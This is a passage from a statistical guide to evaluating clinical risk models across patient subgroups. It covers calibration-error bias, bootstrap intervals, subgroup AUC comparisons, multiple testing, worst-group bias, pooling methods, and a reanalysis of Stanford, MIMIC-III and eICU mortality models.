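Underestimating calibration error is a particular risk in small subgroups. A curve fitted to few patients will get the direction of the error wrong more often, so a real fault could look smaller in a minority group than in the majority. The method was also not clearly more accurate overall for absolute error, since a conventional estimate with 15 bins of equal size did about as well as the main version. Sadatsafavi and colleagues add that the method does not extend to E50 and E90, though they think it may be less sensitive to a biased smoother than their own corrections are.

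### Bootstrap intervals fold the error again

Percentile bootstrap intervals make the bias worse. In the smaller subgroup from the first table, a perfectly calibrated model's curve differs from the diagonal by chance, with a standard error of 0.020. Each resample is drawn from these same patients, so it keeps this error and adds a second one of about the same size. Together, the two errors have a standard deviation of about 0.028. The average ACE is 0.80 times the standard deviation, so it is 0.016 across test sets but 0.023 across resamples, which shifts the interval upward.

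The bootstrap interval also never contains zero, because the ACE of every resample is positive. An interval above zero is therefore not evidence of miscalibration, since it occurs in every subgroup, including those where the model is perfectly calibrated.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues suggest correcting the ACE inside the bootstrap. The evaluator refits the calibration curve in each resample, computes the ACE with global plug-in or global inversion, and uses the usual quantiles of the results as the interval. Both methods can return exactly zero. If the chosen method does so in at least 2.5% of resamples, the 95% interval starts at zero, and the evaluator can call the data compatible with perfect calibration.

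The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested the coverage of these intervals. The correction in each resample removes roughly the noise that resampling added, but not the noise already in the original test set. The corrected values will therefore tend to center on the uncorrected ACE, so the interval may still be too high.

For squared error, *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate that multiplies the errors of different patients in the same bin. These products average zero if the model is calibrated, whereas the square of a single patient's error is always positive. The paper then derives an interval from the estimate's theoretical distribution, which differs between calibrated and miscalibrated models. The interval includes zero when the estimate is small enough. In simulations with 100 cases, the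 paper's 90% intervals had about the right coverage, while the bootstrap's coverage was far too low when the true error was small.

Sun and colleagues also evaluated a model that distinguishes people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. For the square root of the squared calibration error, the bootstrap interval was 3.0% to 11.3% and the interval from their own method was 0 to 8.3%. They write that the bootstrap suggests miscalibration and their method suggests the opposite, which goes too far because an interval reaching 8.3% is also compatible with a serious error. Their theory assumes that predictions cover the whole range of probabilities, with many cases in every bin. A subgroup in which nearly everyone has a risk below 10% does not meet this condition.

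An evaluator can use simulation to test whether an observed ACE is larger than chance would produce. Lane describes a method called consistency resampling, which draws predicted risks from the test set and generates new outcomes from an assumed calibration curve. If that curve is the diagonal, the simulated ACEs show the variation expected from a perfectly calibrated model with these predictions. An observed ACE higher than 95% of the simulated values is evidence of real miscalibration. This method works even with few events, when the normal approximation behind the noise floor is poor, but it does not provide an interval for the size of the error.

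### A higher error in the larger subgroup

Folding bias inflates calibration error more in smaller subgroups, so a higher error in a larger subgroup needs another explanation. Harris, Wang and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*. They fitted a logistic regression to the records of 6,940 patients in a Pennsylvania health system, 29.6% of whom developed cardiovascular disease within three years. The ICI was 0.015 for the 4,109 Black patients and between 0.008 and 0.012 for female patients, male patients and the smaller group of 2,443 White patients.

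The incidence was 35.9% in Black patients and 20.7% in White patients. The higher incidence raises the floor for Black patients, which partly offsets the effect of their larger sample. With a two-parameter curve, the rough formula gives a floor of 0.008 for Black patients and 0.009 for White patients. Folding would therefore make the ICI slightly lower for Black patients than for White patients, so it cannot explain why the ICI was higher for Black patients.

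The gap could still be due to chance. Near the floor, an ICI can easily vary by a third to a half of its value from one sample to another, and the article gives no intervals for the ICI by race. A more flexible curve would also raise the floor. With four effective parameters, the floor for Black patients would be about 0.012, not far below the observed 0.015.

Harris and colleagues attribute the higher value to the diversity of risk factors among Black patients. Diversity alone does not cause miscalibration, since a model can be accurate at every level of risk in a very diverse group. A more specific possibility is that some inputs relate differently to the outcome in Black patients. The model adds a fixed amount for Black race but gives age, smoking and blood pressure the same weights for everyone. If age mattered less for Black patients, for example, the model would tend to underestimate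 risk in younger Black patients and overestimate it in older ones.

The researchers computed the subgroup results on the same patients they used to fit the model. A logistic regression with an input for Black race always predicts the right total number of events among Black patients in its training data, so the observed-to-expected ratio of 1.00 for this group is not evidence of good calibration. (The article also gives a ratio of 0.985 for the whole cohort, which is impossible if the ratio is 1.00 for both women and men.) Evaluating the model on its training data probably makes the ICI too low as well.

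Folding explains the result for another subgroup in the same study much better. For the 261 patients who used both cocaine and methamphetamine, the ICI was 0.036, compared with 0.011 for cocaine alone and 0.009 for methamphetamine alone. The other reported measures imply an incidence of about 20% in this group, which puts the noise floor near 0.028. Harris and colleagues rightly attribute the high value largely to the small sample. The model may still underestimate these patients' risk, since they had 21% more events than it predicted, but 261 patients are too few to tell.

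## Comparing subgroups: differences, many comparisons and the worst group

To assess whether a model works better for one subgroup than for another, the evaluator needs a confidence interval for the difference between their AUCs. A table with a separate interval for each subgroup's AUC does not show this directly.

### Why overlapping intervals do not mean equal performance

Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.80 in one subgroup and 0.86 in another, each with a standard error of 0.02. The 95% intervals, 0.76 to 0.84 and 0.82 to 0.90, overlap, so many readers would conclude that the two groups may well have the same AUC.

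The interval for the difference leads to another conclusion. The subgroups consist of different patients, so their errors are independent and the variances add:

SE of the difference = √(0.02² + 0.02²) = 0.028

The difference is 0.06, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.005 to 0.115, which excludes zero.

Two intervals stop overlapping only when the difference between the estimates exceeds the sum of their half-widths, which is 0.078 here. But a difference of 0.055 is already statistically significant, because one estimate is rarely far too low by chance while the other is far too high in the same test set. When two 95% intervals of equal width just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.006, well below 0.05.

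Readers can still judge the significance of some differences by eye. A difference is significant if the two 95% intervals do not overlap, and usually not significant if one subgroup's interval contains the other's estimate. Otherwise, judging significance requires a calculation.

### Twenty overlaps out of 21

PRISM is a language-model system that predicts diagnoses, intensive care admission, deterioration and death for emergency patients. Shafiq, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis*, compared its AUC between the sexes, five age bands and five ethnicity groups. Of the 21 pairs this gives, only ages 40 to 54 and 85 and over have confidence intervals that don't overlap. The paper reports no separation by sex or ethnicity, but notes that overlap is not a formal test of equal performance.

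| | Patients | AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1,391 | 0.929 (0.903–0.942) |
| Asian | 225 | 0.923 (0.895–0.943) |
| Other | 468 | 0.915 (0.883–0.937) |
| White | 3,761 | 0.892 (0.873–0.906) |
| Hispanic | 511 | 0.822 (0.774–0.923) |

The intervals for Black and White patients overlap by only 0.003. Their widths correspond to standard errors of about 0.010 and 0.008, so the difference of 0.037 has an interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.06. I repeated this calculation for all 21 pairs, adjusting for the asymmetry of the published intervals. Six differences have intervals that exclude zero, some only barely, and four of the six are between age bands.

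Shafiq and colleagues also write that the confidence interval for Hispanic patients contains the estimate for every other ethnicity group, and that one therefore cannot reliably conclude from the data that performance differs. But the interval ends at 0.923, below the estimate of 0.929 for Black patients. The result for Hispanic patients is still very imprecise, as Shafiq and colleagues say. The true AUC could be close to that of the other groups or more than 0.1 lower, which is a good reason for the further evaluation they recommend.

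### Two groups of patients or two models

When an evaluator compares two models within one subgroup, the same patients supply both AUCs. If chance has put some patients in the test set who are hard to rank, both models will suffer. The variance of the difference is therefore

V<sub>1</sub> + V<sub>2</sub> − 2C

where C is the covariance between the two estimates. For two separate groups of patients, C is zero.

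With the bootstrap, the evaluator handles the two cases as follows:

- To compare two subgroups, draw a resample of each, compute the AUC in both and record the difference.
- To compare two models in one subgroup, draw one resample, compute both models' AUCs on the same drawn patients and record the difference.

In either case, the recorded differences give a percentile interval. If the two subgroups share patients, as women and Black patients do, the evaluator should resample the whole test set and pick out both subgroups from each resample.

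Testing two models on the same patients can make the confidence interval for the difference between them much narrower. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues, 2026) converted five models of death within a year of a heart transplant into nomograms, which are scoring charts that a doctor can add up by hand. The study tested 28 models on 9,255 patients, 859 of whom died. One short nomogram had an AUC of 0.624 and a competing model had 0.647, each with an interval about 0.04 wide. The interval for the difference ran from 0.011 to 0.036 because both models were tested on the same patients. It would have run from about −0.005 to 0.051 if the results had come from different patients.

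Comparisons between racial groups lack this advantage. Another model in the study had an AUC of 0.660 for White recipients and 0.615 for Black recipients. This difference is almost twice as large, but its interval runs from about −0.002 to 0.092.

Every model had a lower AUC for Black than for White recipients, by 0.030 to 0.069. Pigot and colleagues infer that a gap this general comes from the predictors and the patients, not from how a particular model was built. That is reasonable, but the consistency of the gap does not rule out chance. All 28 models used the same 222 deaths among Black recipients, and if those deaths happened to be unusually hard to predict, every model would show the gap. The 28 gaps are therefore much weaker evidence than 28 gaps from different hospitals would be.

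### A missing difference and a proven similarity

When a test finds no significant difference, the subgroups may be alike, or the test set may have too few events to tell them apart. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN* that an audit's output looks the same in both cases. They audited models of 16 artificial diseases across 15 patient characteristics, such as race, insurance and income. How often a characteristic reached significance was only moderately correlated with the size of its gap (0.56). The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest gap the test could reliably detect for that characteristic. Whether a gap reaches significance therefore depends partly on how much data there is for that characteristic.

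To show that two subgroups are similar, an evaluator first has to decide how large a gap would matter. The whole interval for the difference then has to lie within that margin. With a margin of 0.05 in AUC, four invented results would lead to these conclusions:

| Difference in AUC (95% interval) | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) | Any gap is too small to matter |
| 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.13) | Too few events to tell |
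| 0.03 (0.01 to 0.05) | A real gap, but within the margin |
| 0.09 (0.06 to 0.12) | A real gap that matters |

The top two results have the same estimate, and neither is statistically significant. Only the top one is evidence of similar performance.

Pigot and colleagues used a margin of this kind to compare each nomogram with the model it came from. The nomogram had to keep more than 90% of the original model's discrimination above chance. An AUC of 0.645 is 0.145 above chance, so the nomogram had to lose less than 0.0145. They could test this narrow margin with 859 deaths because the comparison was paired. A study would need more than 3,000 deaths in each of two racial groups to show that their AUCs are equally close.

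They also asked whether converting a model to a nomogram changed the gap between groups, and every interval for the change included zero. They argue that a change large enough to remove a gap of 0.030 to 0.069 would have been detectable, because the intervals extended a median of 0.028 on each side. They are right to argue from the size of effect that the data can rule out. But half the intervals were wider than the median, and some could have been too wide to detect a change of 0.030.

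### How many events a comparison needs

The power of a comparison is the chance that it gives a significant result when the difference is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The table shows roughly how many events are needed for 80% power when the AUC is near 0.80 and the outcome is rare. These estimates use the textbook formula from the section on confidence intervals.

| True difference in AUC | Events needed in each of two equal subgroups | Events needed in the smaller subgroup if the other is very large |
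|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 110 | 56 |
| 0.05 | 450 | 220 |
| 0.03 | 1,240 | 620 |

At an incidence of 2%, each subgroup needs 22,500 patients to yield 450 events. Enlarging the majority group reduces the uncertainty in the difference less and less, because the smaller group's sampling error soon accounts for nearly all of it.

Published guidance mostly concerns the size of a study as a whole. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) provides some of the support for the rules of thumb mentioned earlier. It tested six published models on samples drawn repeatedly from a large dataset. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites the statistician Ewout Steyerberg's advice to have preferably more than 250 events and 250 non-events, so that a study can detect small but important differences.

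For the covid-19 model described earlier, Riley and colleagues calculated that an AUC interval 0.1 wide required 149 events, compared with 408 for a calibration slope interval 0.3 wide. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* adds calculations for measures that depend on a decision threshold. In the same example, estimating these measures required fewer patients than estimating the calibration slope.

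An evaluator can apply these targets to each subgroup, but the estimated difference between two subgroups will be less precise than either subgroup's estimate. If both AUC intervals are 0.1 wide, the interval for the difference is 0.14 wide, and the comparison has at least 80% power only for gaps of about 0.10 or more. If both slope intervals are 0.3 wide, the interval for the difference is 0.42 wide, and the evaluator could easily miss a difference between slopes of 0.8 and 1.0.

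These calculations also require a guess at the model's performance, which is hardest to make for the groups that earlier studies neglected. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Riley, 2025) replaces the single guess with a range of plausible values. An evaluator can then choose a sample size that has, for example, a 90% chance of giving a narrow enough interval.

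*powerROC* (2025) is a web tool that calculates sample sizes for estimating one model's AUC or for comparing two models. A calculation for two models tested on the same patients would give too small a sample for comparing two subgroups, because it assumes the two AUC estimates are correlated, and estimates from separate groups of patients are not.

### Many comparisons

Five racial or ethnic groups make ten pairs. If a model has the same AUC in all five and the evaluator tests every pair at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 29%. Adding age bands, more metrics and more outcomes raises that chance.

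The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Roy and colleagues used, is less strict. It aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among the significant results at or below 5%:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 2 × 0.05/m, and so on up to 0.05.
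3. Find the largest p-value that is at or below its limit. Treat it and all smaller ones as significant.

Suppose five comparisons give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60. The Bonferroni limit is 0.01, so only 0.004 is significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the three smallest p-values are significant.

The difference between Black and White patients in the PRISM results has a p-value of roughly 0.01, well above the Bonferroni limit of 0.0024 for 21 comparisons. The difference is therefore suggestive but not established, though it would still be wrong to report that the two groups do not differ.

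Every correction for multiple comparisons makes real gaps harder to find, and subgroup comparisons usually have little power already. In a safety evaluation, missing a real gap can be worse than investigating a false one. Evaluators can limit the loss of power by naming a few main comparisons in advance, such as each group against the largest, and correcting only for those. For the rest, they can publish every interval and state how many comparisons they made.

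### Testing whether calibration differs between groups

Pigot and colleagues tested for differences in calibration by adding group terms to the logistic regressions that estimate the calibration intercept and slope. For the intercept, they compared these two equations, where g is the patient's group:

logit P(Y = 1) = α + logit p

logit P(Y = 1) = α<sub>g</sub> + logit p

The top equation has one intercept for everybody. The bottom one has a separate intercept for each group, so it can show that the model overestimates risk more in one group than in another. For the slope, they compared

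logit P(Y = 1) = α<sub>g</sub> + β logit p

logit P(Y = 1) = α<sub>g</sub> + β<sub>g</sub> logit p

Both slope equations allow separate intercepts, so any improvement in fit comes from the slopes alone.

The equation with more terms always fits the test set at least as well. A likelihood-ratio test shows whether the improvement is larger than chance would usually produce. Its statistic is 2n times the fall in log loss, where n is the number of patients. With four racial or ethnic groups and no real differences, the statistic exceeds 7.8 in about 5% of samples. For 9,255 patients, a statistic of 7.8 corresponds to a fall in log loss of only 0.0004.

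Intercepts and slopes keep the direction of the error, so these tests avoid the folding bias that affects gaps in absolute calibration error. However, the tests can miss differences in the shape of the calibration curve.

Pigot and colleagues ran two tests for sex and two for race or ethnic group on each of the 28 models, 112 tests in all. Three tests had p-values below 0.05. Chance alone would produce five or six on average, and the researchers describe their count as close to what chance would produce.

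The count is weak evidence that calibration was equal, because the tests were far from independent. If all 28 models had made identical predictions, there would have been only four distinct tests, and the number of significant results could only have been 0, 28, 56, 84 or 112. The average would still be 5.6, but the count would be zero about 81% of the time. A low count is therefore unsurprising even when some differences are real.

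Two of the three significant results deserve more attention than the total alone would justify. Both are for the intercept of IMPACT, a published score, and their p-values are 0.002 for race or ethnic group and 0.004 for sex. Pigot and colleagues note that IMPACT is the only one of the five original models that uses race and sex as inputs. Testing IMPACT alone would have required four tests, and both p-values would have been below the Bonferroni limit of 0.0125.

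Small groups also limited the tests. There were 496 deaths among White recipients but only 87 among Hispanic recipients. The error in the predicted odds of death would have had to differ by about 40% between these two groups for a direct comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### The worst group looks worse than it is

Some evaluations report worst-group performance, which is the metric's value in the subgroup where it is poorest. This is relevant to safety, but the estimate is biased because the worst of several noisy estimates is usually worse than that subgroup's true value.

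Suppose a model has a true AUC of 0.80 in each of five subgroups, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.03. The lowest of the five estimates will average 0.765, and the highest 0.835. The evaluation will typically show a gap of 0.07 between the best and worst groups although there is none. The bias grows with the number of subgroups:

| Number of subgroups | Average of the lowest estimated AUC |
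|---|---|
| 2 | 0.783 |
| 5 | 0.765 |
| 10 | 0.754 |
| 20 | 0.744 |
| 60 | 0.730 |

An evaluator who searches for subgroups is in effect comparing many more than 60, so the subgroups found this way need to be tested on fresh data. The bias from selecting the lowest estimate is small when one subgroup is truly much worse than the others, because that subgroup will have the lowest estimate in nearly every test set.

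Small subgroups are the most likely to look worst. If five subgroups have equal true values, but four have a standard error of 0.01 and the fifth has 0.06, the fifth will have the lowest estimate about 43% of the time and the highest just as often.

The bias can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A has a true AUC of 0.80 in all five subgroups, while model B has 0.84 in four and 0.78 in the fifth. Model A has the higher true worst-group AUC. But if each estimate has a standard error of 0.03, model A's lowest estimate averages 0.765, compared with about 0.775 for model B. Model A's lowest estimate falls further below its true value because any of its five subgroups can come out lowest by chance.

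### Taking the worst value in each resample

The bootstrap does not correct this bias. An evaluator might compute all five AUCs in each resample, keep the lowest and use the quantiles of these lowest AUCs as an interval. But resampling adds new chance errors to those already in the test set, as it does for calibration error. The lowest AUC therefore averages about 0.75 across resamples, compared with 0.765 across test sets and a true value of 0.80.

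Even if all five estimates equaled 0.80 exactly, this interval would run from about 0.72 to 0.80, with the true value at its upper end. In most test sets at least one estimate is clearly too low, and the interval ends below 0.80. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this nominal 95% interval contains the true value about 31% of the time.

Reporting the subgroup with the lowest estimate and its ordinary 95% interval works better, but coverage is still about 88% because the interval does not account for how the subgroup was chosen.

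A safer method is to compute a 99% interval for each of the five subgroups. If each interval has 99% coverage, all five will contain their true values at least 95% of the time. The true worst-group AUC then lies between the lowest of the lower limits and the lowest of the upper limits. With five estimates of 0.80, that range is 0.72 to 0.88, which is wide but does not falsely indicate that a subgroup performs poorly. With enough data, the evaluator can instead identify the worst subgroup in one half of the test set and measure its AUC in the other half.

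### Model-based metrics step by step

As described earlier, Miller and colleagues use an evaluation model to borrow information from similar subgroups. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose an equation for the score. A simple version assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, with a mean that depends on the patient's outcome, sex, race and age band. More complex versions add clinical variables and interactions, for example between race and outcome.
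2. Fit the equation to all patients with Bayesian methods, which give several thousand plausible sets of coefficients instead of one.
3. Check how well the equation predicts scores that it was not fitted to. The benchmark is a smooth curve drawn through each subgroup's own scores. If the equation does worse, revise it or return to the ordinary estimate for that subgroup.
4. Use the fitted equation to simulate many scores for patients in the subgroup, and compute the AUC from the simulated scores.
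5. Resample the patients and repeat the estimate to get a confidence interval. Refitting the equation each time is slow, so the researchers also tried a shortcut that gives more weight to the coefficients that fit each resample best.

The choice in the first step determines which gaps the method can find. If the scores are normal with the same spread σ in patients with and without the event, then

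AUC = Φ((μ<sub>1</sub> − μ<sub>0</sub>)/(σ√2))

where μ<sub>1</sub> and μ<sub>0</sub> are the mean scores with and without the event. An equation that adds a fixed amount for race and a fixed amount for the outcome has the same distance between μ<sub>1</sub> and μ<sub>0</sub> in every racial group. It gives every group the same AUC whatever the data show. To find a gap, the equation needs an interaction between race and outcome, or other variables that let the AUC vary.

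Miller and colleagues tested the method on 96,229 hospital admissions of people with diabetes. They trained a model to predict readmission and treated each subgroup's AUC in the full dataset as the true value. They then drew ten samples of 5,000 and tried to recover those values. They also ran simulations with five million patients, varying how the scores depended on race, sex, age and body mass index.

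The improvement over the ordinary estimates was largest in subgroups of 100 patients or fewer. In each of the six simulated settings, at least one evaluation model gave better estimates of all three metrics than the ordinary method. But a model that was too simple could give worse estimates than the ordinary method, even for some large subgroups. The check in step 3 detected this problem in the simulations.

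The table shows how often the 95% intervals for AUC contained the true value in the most difficult of the six simulations. The ranges cover different versions of the equation and of the bootstrap.

| | Readmission data | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary estimates | 95% | 92% |
| Outcome and demographics only | 16–22% | 43–46% |
| Clinical variables added | 86–87% | 51–54% |
| Interactions added as well | 83–89% | 72–87% |

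Miller and colleagues call their method slightly overconfident, which is fair for the better equations in the readmission data. In the simulation, however, intervals from some of the most complex equations missed the true value 28% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Borrowing narrows the intervals, but they do not account for the possibility that the equation is wrong.

### Structured regression and SureMap

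In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) model the performance metric instead of the risk scores. Their test set of 5,000 diabetes patients included only six Hispanic women over 80, and nearly half of the 32 combinations of sex, age and ethnicity had fewer than 25 patients.

Their method starts with the ordinary estimate in each combination and fits a regression to these estimates:

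performance = baseline + sex effect + age effect + race effect + interactions

A penalty shrinks effects that the data do not clearly support, so the estimate for Hispanic women over 80 relies mainly on the separate data for women, older people and Hispanic people. Because the regression includes an interaction for every combination, it can still return the ordinary estimate if the evidence for a difference is strong enough. In the paper's experiments, this method was more accurate than both ordinary estimates and model-based metrics.

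The method needs a separate regression for each metric, and it assumes that the ordinary estimates are right on average. Estimates of absolute calibration error are biased in small subgroups, so an evaluator would have to correct that bias before using the regression.

SureMap, which Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, introduced, uses a similar additive structure but a different way of choosing how much to borrow. In its simplest form, it pulls each subgroup's estimate toward the average of all subgroups:

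pooled estimate = w × subgroup estimate + (1 − w) × average

w = τ²/(τ² + SE²)

Here τ describes how much true performance varies between subgroups, and SE is the subgroup's standard error. A large subgroup has a small standard error, so w is close to 1 and its estimate hardly moves. The full method also pulls estimates toward those of other subgroups of the same sex, age or race. It chooses how far to pull them using Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that predicts the error of the pooled estimates without setting any data aside.

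Khodak and colleagues tested SureMap on about 100,000 records of diabetes patients, divided by race, sex and age. They used it to estimate how often a model wrongly predicted where patients in each subgroup went after their hospital stay. SureMap's estimates were significantly more accurate than those of the alternatives, including structured regression, and the improvement was greatest in subgroups with little data.

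SureMap can also use summary results from other organizations that test the same model. In an experiment with census data from 50 states and territories, this typically halved the error of the ordinary estimates. Several hospitals could combine results this way without sharing patient records, although the experiment did not involve hospitals.

The method also works for AUC, but its standard version assumes that uncertainty depends on the number of patients in a subgroup. For rare outcomes, the uncertainty depends mainly on the number of events, so an evaluator should use each subgroup's own standard error in the method.

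### How pooling can hide a real gap

Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are biased toward "less disparity" and could lead to overly optimistic conclusions about fairness.

Suppose the average AUC is 0.80 and τ is 0.03. A small subgroup has an estimated AUC of 0.70 with a standard error of 0.06, so w is 0.2 and the pooled estimate is 0.78. Pooling has shrunk the subgroup's gap from the average from 0.10 to 0.02. This removes most of a false alarm if the low estimate was due to chance, but hides most of a real gap if the model's true AUC in this subgroup is 0.70.

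Pooling can make AUC estimates more accurate on average but less accurate for the subgroup that matters most, the one where the model performs worst. In the example, the estimate for a small subgroup whose true AUC is 0.80 has a typical error of 0.06 without pooling and 0.012 with it. If the subgroup's true AUC is 0.70 instead, pooling raises the typical error from 0.06 to about 0.08. When most subgroups are close to the average, pooling will still look better in an experiment that averages the error over all of them.

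Pooled estimates are also correlated with each other, which Miller and colleagues say can complicate estimates of the gap between groups. An evaluator should therefore compute the difference within each resample rather than add the variances of the two pooled estimates. Pooling moves a small subgroup's result substantially, so readers need to see the ordinary estimate and its interval next to the pooled one. In the example, the ordinary interval runs from 0.58 to 0.82, so the hospital would need more data from this group before concluding that the model works as well for them as for other patients.

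## A full evaluation: hospital records from Stanford, MIMIC-III and eICU

Pfohl and colleagues published their evaluation of hospital models in *Scientific Reports* in 2022. The models are now old, but the article gives enough detail for readers to check many of the results. The researchers also tested whether a different training method can help subgroups for which a model performs poorly.

### Five prediction tasks

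The study covers three outcomes at Stanford and in-hospital death in two intensive care databases, MIMIC-III and eICU. The last column shows the number of events expected in each test set, which was a quarter of the cohort.

| Data | Outcome | Patients | Incidence | Expected events in test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Death in hospital | 212,140 | 2.1% | 1,117 |
| Stanford | Stay of seven days or more | 212,140 | 20.0% | 10,630 |
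| Stanford | Readmission within 30 days | 212,140 | 5.0% | 2,670 |
| MIMIC-III | Death in hospital | 21,139 | 13.2% | 699 |
| eICU | Death in hospital | 30,680 | 11.5% | 881 |

The Stanford models make predictions at admission. They use diagnoses, medication orders, laboratory tests and other items already in the patient's record, along with age, sex, race and ethnicity. The intensive care models use measurements from the first 48 hours of the stay, so the researchers left out patients with shorter stays.

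MIMIC-III has a tenth as many patients as Stanford but almost two-thirds as many deaths, because intensive care patients are much sicker. Even so, we would expect only about 12 deaths among test patients aged 18 to 29, and the researchers note that their AUC estimates for this group varied widely.

### Intervals pooled over five models

Pfohl and colleagues divided the training patients into five parts and trained five copies of each model. For each copy, they held out a different part and used it to decide when to stop training. Any two copies therefore had three-quarters of their training patients in common.

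To get a confidence interval, they drew 1,000 resamples of the test set, keeping the number of patients with and without the event fixed in each subgroup. They computed the metric for all five copies on every resample, then took the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the 5,000 results.

The pooled interval combines the uncertainty from having a limited number of test patients with the differences between the five copies. A hospital that has chosen one copy needs an interval for that copy alone, and the pooled interval will usually be too wide. The pooled interval is probably too narrow for a researcher who wants to know how well the training method works in general, because the copies were trained on much the same patients. One unusual copy can also stretch the interval in one direction, since it supplies a fifth of the values.

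Fixing the number of deaths also makes the intervals for log loss and calibration error too narrow, as described earlier. For the Stanford mortality model, the overall loss was 0.090, with an interval from 0.088 to 0.091. The number of deaths in a test set of this size would vary with a standard deviation of about 33, and allowing for that would widen the interval to roughly 0.086 to 0.094.

### AUC by race, sex and age

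The mortality model had an overall AUC of 0.827 (interval 0.81 to 0.83) and an ACE of 0.0027 (0.0012 to 0.0035). Predicting the 2.1% incidence for every patient would give a loss of 0.102. The model's loss was 0.090, which gives it a skill score of about 0.12.

| Subgroup | Expected deaths in test set | AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 166 | 0.84 (0.81–0.86) |
| Black | 41 | 0.82 (0.77–0.87) |
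| Hispanic | 173 | 0.84 (0.82–0.87) |
| Other | 181 | 0.84 (0.81–0.86) |
| White | 560 | 0.80 (0.79–0.82) |
| Female | 489 | 0.85 (0.83–0.86) |
| Male | 629 | 0.78 (0.77–0.86) |
| 18–29 | 43 | 0.73 (0.64–0.80) |
| 30–44 | 72 | 0.89 (0.86–0.92) |
| 45–54 | 129 | 0.82 (0.78–0.85) |
| 55–64 | 237 | 0.82 (0.80–0.84) |
| 65–74 | 280 | 0.79 (0.76–0.81) |
| 75–89 | 359 | 0.73 (0.70–0.75) |

White patients are the largest racial group, yet their AUC is the lowest of the five. We would not expect this if the model had simply fitted the majority best. The confidence interval for Black patients is more than three times as wide as the interval for White patients, so the model could be either worse or better at ranking Black patients by risk than it is for any other racial group.

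The confidence interval for men looks wrong because it extends 0.08 above the estimate but only 0.01 below. With about 629 deaths, it should run from roughly 0.76 to 0.80. Pooling could make the interval this lopsided only if one of the five copies had an AUC near 0.85 for men while the others stayed near 0.77, so a misprint is more likely. The printed interval contains the whole interval for women, whereas with the expected interval the difference between women and men would be clear.

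### Calibration error and the noise floor

Pfohl and colleagues single out Black patients, the youngest patients and the oldest patients as subgroups with poorer calibration. The table compares each subgroup's ACE with the noise floor from folding bias. The floors come from the rough formula given earlier, for a curve with two parameters, and not from the article.

| | ACE (95% interval) | Estimated noise floor | ACE as a share of incidence |
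|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 0.0027 (0.0012–0.0035) | 0.0007 | 13% |
| Black | 0.0065 (0.0043–0.011) | 0.0035 | 33% |
| 18–29 | 0.0063 (0.0053–0.0076) | 0.0012 | 91% |
| 75–89 | 0.0068 (0.0035–0.010) | 0.0024 | 17% |

For Black patients, the ACE of 0.0065 is less than twice the floor. The floor would be 0.0025 if chance could only shift the whole curve up or down, but chance can also tilt the curve, which raises the floor. By a normal approximation, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ACE at least this high in about 1 in 15 test sets. The researchers also picked this group out of 13 because its error was high. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model is miscalibrated for Black patients, but it is a reason to test the model on more of them. If the error is real, it is large, about a third of the average risk.

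The evidence is much stronger for patients aged 18 to 29, whose ACE is about five times the floor and nearly as large as their incidence of 0.0069. The article does not give the direction of the error, but a model that underpredicted by this much would predict almost no deaths, so this one more likely predicts about twice as many as occur. The oldest patients have a slightly higher ACE, but relative to their risk the error is less than a fifth as large as it is for patients aged 18 to 29.

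### Other ways to train the model

Pfohl and colleagues compared ordinary training on all the data with four alternatives:

- Separate models: train one model for each subgroup, using only that subgroup's patients.
- Balanced sampling: show the model equal numbers of patients from each subgroup during training.
- Worst-group selection: train many versions and keep the one with the best result in its worst subgroup.
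- Worst-group training: change the training itself so that it concentrates on the subgroup with the poorest performance. Researchers call this distributionally robust optimization (DRO).

In the basic version of DRO, each subgroup k has a weight λ<sub>k</sub>, and training repeats three steps:

1. Compute the log loss ℓ<sub>k</sub> in each subgroup on a small batch of training patients.
2. Multiply each weight λ<sub>k</sub> by exp(ηℓ<sub>k</sub>), where η controls how fast the weights change, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
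3. Adjust the model slightly to reduce the weighted sum of the losses.

Because loss depends on incidence, the weights can quickly shift toward the subgroup with more events. Suppose the losses stay at 0.037 for patients aged 30 to 44 and 0.170 for those aged 75 to 89, as in the earlier example. With η = 1, the ratio of the older group's weight to the younger group's grows by 14% every round and is 14 times its starting value after 20 rounds.

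The researchers therefore tried versions of DRO that subtract the entropy, adjust for group size, or give more weight to subgroups with a low AUC. When they applied DRO to age bands for the mortality model, performance worsened mostly for younger patients, and the version based on AUC did the most harm.

### Few improvements over ordinary training

None of the alternatives consistently beat ordinary training on all the data. For the Stanford mortality model, the article gives these exceptions within subgroups:

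| Alternative | Subgroup | Metric | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced sampling | Black | ACE | −0.0035 (−0.0089 to −0.00048) |
| Separate models | 18–29 | ACE | −0.0030 (−0.0052 to −0.00058) |
| Separate models | 30–44 | ACE | −0.0027 (−0.0044 to −0.0016) |
| DRO | 75–89 | ACE | −0.0037 (−0.0057 to −0.00045) |
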